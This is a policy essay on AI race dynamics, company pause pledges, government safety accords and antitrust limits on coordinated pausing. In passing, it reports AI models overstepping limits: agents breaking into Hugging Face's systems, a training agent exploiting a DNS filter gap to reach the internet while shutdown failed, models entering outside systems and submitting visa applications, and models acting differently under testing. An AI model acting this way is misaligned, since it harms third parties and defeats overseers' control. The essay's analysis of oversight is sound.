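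In June 2026 Anthropic applied the same condition to a pause. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how its models increasingly help to build their successors. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the key sentence, in which Anthropic expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require systems for verifying a slowdown, which did not exist, though Anthropic promised to help develop them. Olson and Schechner report in the Wall Street Journal that the company was cautious because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and any developer that continued during a pause could take the lead.

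Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, doubts that this was a genuine call to slow down and thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. The statement doesn't show whether he is right, because a developer with no wish to stop could safely make it as long as nobody could verify a pause. Work on verification would be better evidence of sincerity, since it would remove the lack of verification as an excuse for not pausing.

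Anthropic's rivals also have conditions, which mostly allow them to lower their safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would not do this lightly and would keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

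Each company can defend its clause, because one careful developer among several careless ones may give up a lot and achieve little. But together, the clauses allow the least careful developer to loosen everyone else's standards.

### The race to the top

Amodei predicts the opposite, a "race to the top" in which the most careful developer leads the others to take more care. He expects this to happen through pressure from recruits, customers and the press, and through the spread of published safety techniques, which anyone can use.

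Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates its first framework to December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. But developers made safety commitments to governments at the Bletchley summit in between, and OpenAI may have been responding to those. OpenAI also promised embedded evaluators almost as soon as Amodei had, which fits the theory better, though OpenAI's pilot is much narrower than what Anthropic offered.

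In both cases, a way of testing and reporting spread much better than the promise to halt. OpenAI made its requirements adjustable in 2025. Anthropic, which was supposed to set the example, withdrew its promise in 2026, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Even if that is true, the rewards for good behaviour have not been enough to sustain a firm commitment to stop.

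In August 2026 the roles were reversed. OpenAI slowed down, and Anthropic had the chance to follow.

### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed the work gradually. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and delayed it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

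On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the full extent of the slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did many other uses of Astra.

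OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and to extend its monitoring, which had previously covered only the work it considered riskiest. If the new system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, and OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

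The framework deserves some of the credit, since a Critical rating requires safeguards during development and OpenAI held work back. But it had not prevented the break-in by other models. Most of its text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, and OpenAI was already rewriting it.

Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one. Yet Anthropic also had incidents that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes two of them partly to a failure of operational security and to models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's policy did not require it to match the pause, but its decision not to was a poor result for the race to the top.

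OpenAI's new defences failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter for the domain name system (which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use) and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

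OpenAI's pause was broader this time. After stopping the affected run, it suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would not resume until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further with simulated attacks. The pause ended on 1 October. Later that month, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

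OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most important work for a week or two when it has a concrete reason. But OpenAI was reacting to its own accidents, and it alone decided when the danger had passed, so the pauses are weak evidence of how it would act if the danger were less visible or the repair took a year.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators could make such decisions less private. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also miss how a company supervises its models internally, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

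METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the kind of access outsiders used to get. METR had ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Six METR employees now have desks and company computers at Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. If Anthropic redacts something, METR may say whether a conclusion depends on it. METR's first assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic is also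 working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

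The point about authority is hard to answer. Six people with good access may well notice if Anthropic breaks a promise, which is valuable to rivals who want to know whether its restraint is real. But the six cannot make Anthropic stop, and the arrangement doesn't specify how other developers should respond.

### What a single company's policy leaves out

Mengesha calls this lack of a joint response the coordination gap. Safety frameworks focus on preventing harm inside one company, on the assumption that somebody will know what to do if prevention fails. They have no clear triggers for cases that involve more than one company or fall between categories. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a developer's systems but fails to improve itself, and everyone is unsure how dangerous it is.

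Uncertainty about how others will respond can by itself prevent cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a disaster. When nobody knows how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Developers are in a similar position, because they disagree about where the danger begins and do not know what their rivals would do at that point. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents, and each decided on its own whether to pause.

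Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies that filed good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

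In an assurance game, the plans alone could help, because each developer would know what to expect. At L = 100, restraint would depend on the bond. If a developer that ignores its trigger has a 50% chance of exposure, a bond of 20 amounts to an expected penalty of 10. That is more than the 6 needed to protect existing restraint, but less than the 18 needed to make restraint worthwhile against a rival that races. Mengesha concedes that companies might file impressive plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that they might use their influence to narrow the list of scenarios.

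### When stopping alone helps

Without any such arrangement, a developer that pauses may let a competitor take the lead. In the earlier example of a careful and a careless developer, the chance of catastrophe rises from 20% to 24.4% if only the careful one stops. Anthropic made essentially this argument for dropping its promise.

The case against a unilateral pause weakens if the rival might copy it. Suppose the careless rival will race if the careful developer races, but will copy a pause with probability q. The chance of catastrophe after a pause is then 2% × q + 24.4% × (1 − q), which is below 20% whenever q is above about one in five. Whether a one-in-five chance is realistic depends on the rival's L. A rival with L = 300 gains by copying a pause it believes is real, but a rival with L = 100 will race even if the careful developer pauses.

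A pause can also be worthwhile even if no other developer joins it. When the danger comes from a developer's own experiments, as it did in OpenAI's training runs, stopping the experiments removes that danger regardless of what others do. A developer with a six-month lead can also stop for two months and still be ahead. It can do this only until its lead is gone, at which point Anthropic's promise to delay would also lapse.

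## Pledges to governments: 2023, Seoul and the 2026 White House accord

A government can get several rival companies to make the same promise on the same day, without waiting for a legislature, while a company that holds back alone can only hope its rivals will copy it. The US government secured such pledges in July 2023 and September 2026, and the British and South Korean governments did so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All three pledges are voluntary.

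### What a government adds

When companies write their own safety frameworks, rivals can struggle to tell whether two promises are equivalent. A government can give every company the same text to sign. It also brings publicity, which helps create common knowledge, because a chief executive who signs beside a president knows that every other signatory is watching.

Such pledges usually also carry an implied threat of a law if companies break them. In the two-developer example at L = 100, suppose a breach brings a 20% chance of a law that would reduce each developer's payoff by 35. The expected loss is 7, just enough to outweigh the 6 that a developer gains by racing against a slow rival. But the law would apply to every developer, including those that kept the pledge, and once one developer has raced, the law may pass whatever the other does. If a second breach raises the chance of a law only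 from 20% to 30%, the second developer gains 18 by joining the race, against an added expected loss of 3.5. So the threat can help prevent a race from starting, but it does little to restore restraint once one developer has raced.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, and nine more by July 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, including one from China | Six American companies |
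| Main duties | Test models before release, protect model weights, report capabilities and limits, label AI-made sound and images | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and build or release nothing that would exceed them | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Deadlines | None | A framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 | None at signing; the first dates came in December |
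| Who checks | Nobody | Each company explains how outsiders take part, if they do | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The first seven signatories in 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their eight commitments also included sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and researching harms to society. The commitments included no rule for when a company should stop, and the companies meant them to last until regulations covered substantially the same ground.

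Signatories of the Seoul pledge promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if they could not keep its risks below that point. As written, this is the closest of the three pledges to a promise to pause. It also reached beyond the United States and its allies, since the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed it.

However, each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody has the job of deciding whether it has kept its word. That makes it hard to say whether Anthropic, which signed in Seoul, broke its pledge in February 2026 when it withdrew its promise to stop. The same difficulty arose in August 2025, when TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its word by publishing safety information about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model too late. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

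### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

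A zero here means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The company may still have good security, since it has good reason not to tell thieves how it guards its weights. A company can also describe its precautions well and carry them out badly. OpenAI's top score measured disclosure and could not have predicted the Hugging Face incident of the following summer. But rivals have to judge by what companies disclose. If 11 of 16 companies show nothing about how they keep a promise, the promise gives their rivals little reason to hold back.

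Twelve companies published safety frameworks after Seoul. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall was in practices that a competitor had already adopted.

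These criteria go beyond the Seoul pledge, so a low score does not prove that a company broke it. But one of the most common omissions was a capability threshold for pausing development, which is close to what the signatories had promised to write down. Most companies also did not quantify the risk they would accept. A company can therefore publish a framework by the deadline without including the part that would bind the company.

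### The four layers of the 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, not AI that surpasses humans. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump ordered the government that day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia.

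The commitment itself takes up a single page. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes much of its wording. Each company promises to set up four layers:

1. **Controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
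2. **An internal team.** Staff with the necessary authority ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls are operating as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

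The first layer covers training as well as release, which is appropriate given the failures of 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the wording on hacking to incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

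The fourth layer could matter as well. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A safety team that reports directly to independent directors can bypass executives who do not want to listen. But those directors still owe their positions to the company and have to weigh a delay against its commercial interests.

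The phrase "operating as intended" lets an auditor pass an alarm that works as the company intended, even if the company set it far too high. The accord sets no capability threshold or level of acceptable risk, and it names no situation in which a company must stop. AI research is also missing from the areas it names, although automating that research was the main worry of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" two months earlier. The word "like" means that the areas covered could include AI research, but a company that chooses not to examine it can still say it kept its promise.

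TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. The accord's stated aim is to give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. It doesn't mention rivals, who in an assurance game need evidence before they can safely slow down. The evaluators inside Anthropic can publish their risk analysis without the company's permission, which is more than the accord requires.

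### Safer racing is still racing

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, but they can still help. If good controls halved every chance of catastrophe in the two-developer example, the risk when both developers race would fall from 20% to 10%, a large improvement if both were going to race anyway.

But lower risk also makes racing more attractive. At L = 300, a developer with a slow rival originally got 43 by going slowly and 23 by racing. With every risk halved, it gets 46.5 by going slowly and 51.5 by racing. This turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers who previously trusted each other to go slowly, and ran a 2% risk, would now race and run a 10% risk. Real controls would not halve every risk exactly, but the example suggests that controls help most when companies are already racing, which is roughly the situation in 2026, and that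 they cannot replace a limit on speed.

### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it nonbinding, which is legally correct. A Newsweek commentary argued that morality is perhaps the last word anyone would associate with American boardrooms, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest by the site Newsroom America.

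The phrase may still mean something, because six executives gave their word personally and in public, and one who broke it would embarrass himself and the president. The prospect of embarrassment could deter a breach that people would notice. It does less to prevent a quiet one, such as giving an auditor too little access or seldom convening a committee.

The government can also punish a company without a new law, for instance by giving its contracts to another company. In October, the officials who lead Trump's AI task force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They named no penalty, so a company has to guess what the punishment for a breach would be, and its guess may depend more on its standing with the White House than on how serious the breach is. Finally, American consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that falsely advertised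 its compliance might be liable for the advertising, though not for breaking the accord.

### Who did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and in Seoul, but the six signatories of 2026 include neither of them, nor any Chinese company or smaller American developer. A pledge brokered at the White House tends to cover only the companies invited. In August 2026 the administration had already agreed a voluntary framework with leading AI companies, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller companies were unhappy about it.

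Missing signatories do limited harm to pledges about a company's internal controls. Google's monitoring of its own models is useful whether or not a Chinese rival does the same. A pledge to go slowly would be much more fragile if rivals didn't join. The accord may have been easy to agree partly because its pledges are things each company could do alone without losing much ground.

### What has happened since the signing

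The work in the first two months was mostly organisational. The week after the signing, Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 15 October it adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

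The task force gave Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems. This could fill a gap in the accord, under which reports from the four layers go only to a company's own board. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

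The accord got its first dates on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each of the six companies agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

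These dates make part of the accord easy to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But none of the dates is a deadline for finishing the audits, and a company could meet all three December deadlines before an auditor had examined anything. The standards due in January are each company's own. Anthropic and OpenAI had already given outside evaluators access, so the other four companies probably have to do more to meet the deadlines, provided that the new auditors get comparable access.

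### A start, or a substitute for law

The best argument for pledges is their speed. Trump and the companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and few legislatures could pass a statute in that time. A pledge can also make a later law easier to pass, because a company that has publicly promised to hire an auditor can hardly tell legislators that audits are impossible.

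Governments have turned voluntary pledges into binding rules before. About three months after the first companies signed the 2023 White House commitments, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. California and the European Union later wrote safety frameworks, the main result of the Seoul summit, into binding rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also lists the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a national system. But rules that rest on an executive order can be undone quickly. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

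The signatories of the 2026 White House accord also write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They promise to meet regularly to update their standards, and to maintain the controls whether or not a law requires them.

A pledge can also give governments a reason not to legislate, and there are signs of this. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. A lower chance of legislation weakens the pledge itself, because companies have less to fear if they break it. In the earlier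 example, if a breach brings a 5% chance of a law instead of 20%, the expected loss from a breach falls from 7 to 1.75, and racing is again the better choice for a company.

The two best-known reactions to the accord differ on this point. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start", and two months later he published his outline for legislation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) quotes his more diplomatic words at the White House, "we can win safely". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu takes to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

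There is a reasonable case for Sacks's view that responsibility belongs with the companies. They know their models better than any official does, and they can fix a fault within hours. The accord's opening says every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. A company that takes that responsibility seriously will prevent some accidents that no regulator would have foreseen.

But a developer at L = 100 can take full responsibility for its own product and still do better by racing, and answering to its own board does not change its payoffs. Amodei's description is therefore better, provided that a law or a binding agreement follows. The accord creates teams, auditors and reports that either could later use, but until one exists, each company can still decide how fast to go.

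## A pause agreement between companies, and antitrust law

Rival developers could also sign a contract with each other that sets when all of them must stop. Unlike the White House accord, a contract can limit how fast they develop AI and set a penalty large enough to remove the gain from racing. But in the United States, competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, which exists to keep companies competing.

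### How a coordinated pause would work

The most developed proposal is *Coordinated Pausing*, which the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Felstead (2025), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sets out its steps in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
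3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They too stop developing and deploying similar models, and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Company safety frameworks already provide for tests and sometimes a halt. The scheme adds the notice and the matching pauses. Under this scheme, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on similar models when OpenAI delayed its model Astra in August 2026 over the model's hacking abilities. But no rule required them to respond, and Anthropic carried on.

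The prospect of a matching pause also makes a developer more willing to admit a failure. Suppose that at L = 100 a developer finds a danger while everyone is racing. If it hides the danger and carries on, its expected payoff is 20. If it reports the danger and stops, it gets 47 if its rival also stops, but only 2 if the rival races on. Reporting is therefore better for the developer if the chance of a matching pause is above 40%. But the rival gets 53 by racing on and only 47 by stopping, so it has to be given some other reason to stop.

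Developers would have trouble agreeing on which models were "similar" to the one that failed, since each would have reason to argue that its own was not. A developer that ran its own tests could avoid a pause by running weak ones, although using outside testers would reduce this problem. Tests can also miss a danger that nobody thought to look for.

### From public pressure to legal duty

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

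| Version | What holds a developer to the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers, with a third party running the tests | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but still a risk |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None |

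Public pressure is the weakest of these, and the only one Anthropic faced in August. A pause agreement binds a company much more firmly, because the other signatories could sue if it continued development, and the contract could set the penalty.

With a shared auditor, each developer promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed. The developers are not parties to each other's contracts, so they may be unable to enforce them. But the auditor could tell the other developers which kind of danger to watch for without revealing how capable the failed model was or when its developer had planned to release it. Antitrust lawyers would welcome this, since competitors who know each other's product plans can collude more easily.

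Only a legal requirement reaches developers that would never sign anything.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement and that it was unreasonable.

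A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement. If its rivals then slow down too, that alone does not establish a conspiracy. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without something to suggest that they agreed on it.

If there was an agreement, courts usually judge it in one of two ways. Some kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal *per se* (in themselves), and judges do not consider the reasons for them. For example, if oil companies agree to pump less, the price of petrol rises, so judges see no need to study each case. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, examining an agreement's purpose and effects and weighing its benefits to competition against its harms.

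A joint pause can look like an output restriction, because developers agree to stop making and releasing products they would otherwise compete to sell. Felstead considers a pause the form of safety cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about television rights for college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on rules. The NCAA still lost the case. Felstead thinks that developers with an independent auditor and objective tests could try a similar argument, but the comparison seems strained. Developers regularly release models without a joint pause, so they would have to persuade a judge that a market in *safe* advanced AI cannot exist without one.

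Most other safety cooperation carries less antitrust risk. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold joint testing or the sharing of incident reports, as long as the cooperation doesn't extend to prices or release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any known legal trouble, but they used only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why.

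OpenAI's charter shows how a unilateral promise can turn into an agreement. The charter says that if a careful project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. If the rival consented, two competitors would have agreed that one of them would leave the market.

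### Can safety justify a restraint?

The most awkward precedent for a pause agreement is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition gives better results, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their industry.

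Developers defending a pause would have to make a similar argument, that if they compete freely on speed, one of them will build something catastrophic. So even if a court agreed to use the rule of reason, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' views, thinks it should refuse. This expert fears that once judges can weigh a loss of competition against some other social good, they will have to consider whatever good is in fashion.

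Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't customers. But people who drive over a bridge did not hire the engineer either, so the difference is largely one of scale. Developers might do better to stress how limited their agreement is. The engineers had banned competitive bidding altogether, whereas a pause after a failed test would cover only certain models, and only until the problem was fixed. A court might still reject that defence, which is untested.

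### The better the pact, the stronger the evidence

Felstead points out that the terms a pause needs in order to hold would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors made an agreement, and what it was. These terms require developers to commit themselves, notify each other of failures, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who has not. Careful drafting cannot remove this conflict, because taking out the commitments and penalties would reduce the legal risk but leave little except public pressure to enforce the pause.

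In the two-developer example, legal risk makes cooperation less attractive, because racing carries no comparable legal cost. At L = 100, an agreement that holds is worth 27 to each developer, because each gets 47 instead of 20. If the expected legal cost exceeds 27, neither should sign, however good the contract. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect treble damages, or three times their loss. Suppose a pause costs each developer's customers 10 and they are sure to win. Each developer would then owe 30 and would have been better off racing. With ordinary damages, each would owe 10, and the agreement would still be worth signing.

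The conflict with antitrust law matters less in an assurance game, such as the one at L = 300, where developers need reassurance more than penalties. They can get some of that reassurance without an agreement. Each developer can announce its own policy and let outside evaluators publish what they find, and its rivals can read the results and decide for themselves how to respond. Antitrust law is therefore the biggest obstacle at L = 100, where only an enforceable commitment would help.

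That assumes courts can distinguish public reassurance from a deal. Six days after Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, four consumers asked a court to treat the response to it as a conspiracy.

### The suit against four developers

The consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent everyone in the country who does. They argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a subscription worth less. They are asking for treble damages and an order for the companies to stop.

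The plaintiffs' evidence is all public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, so in their account the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they trace the deal's beginnings to the July statement "Pacing the Frontier".

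Amodei wrote that some conversations about safety would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs also present Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will have a reason not to raise legal doubts in public.

The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, seems to share them. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his warning that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies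 govern its safety.

The claim of an agreement looks weak on the public record, because none of the four executives promised to train models more slowly. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed within days of the essay that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the case goes far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, the companies' discussions in those weeks will matter more than anything their leaders posted.

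In early October the suit was still at the complaint stage, and no court had certified a class (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Even a weak suit can have an effect, because, as Felstead argues, a company's chief lawyer worries about years of litigation as well as about losing. These four companies are now in court even though they have not agreed on a pause.

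### The request for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to the headline, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out.

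Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had already objected on 15 September. In Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he stresses that this is his personal opinion and that Trump sets the policy. He says he is suspicious when companies request both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Trump also rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". The White House accord that Trump signed two weeks later with some of the same companies needed no exemption because it contains no limit on speed.

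Critics outside the government have similar suspicions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse", but offers a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Karpf points out that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion when Amodei proposed to slow down. An expert writing for the Chamber describes a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

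Antitrust concerns about a pause have a good economic basis. A company that knows its rivals will not release a better model next month can keep charging for the one it has and spend less on research. A slowdown also tends to preserve the companies' existing ranking, which benefits the leading company.

However, a pact between four companies would not by itself stop a fifth, such as Meta or a Chinese developer, from catching up. To protect their lead, the four would also need rules that newcomers found hard to meet, and Ferguson warned about this combination. The danger to competition therefore depends heavily on what else the companies obtain from the government.

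Those who favour some protection propose safeguards:

- It would apply only to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability.
- Any pause would have a time limit, and outsiders could review it.
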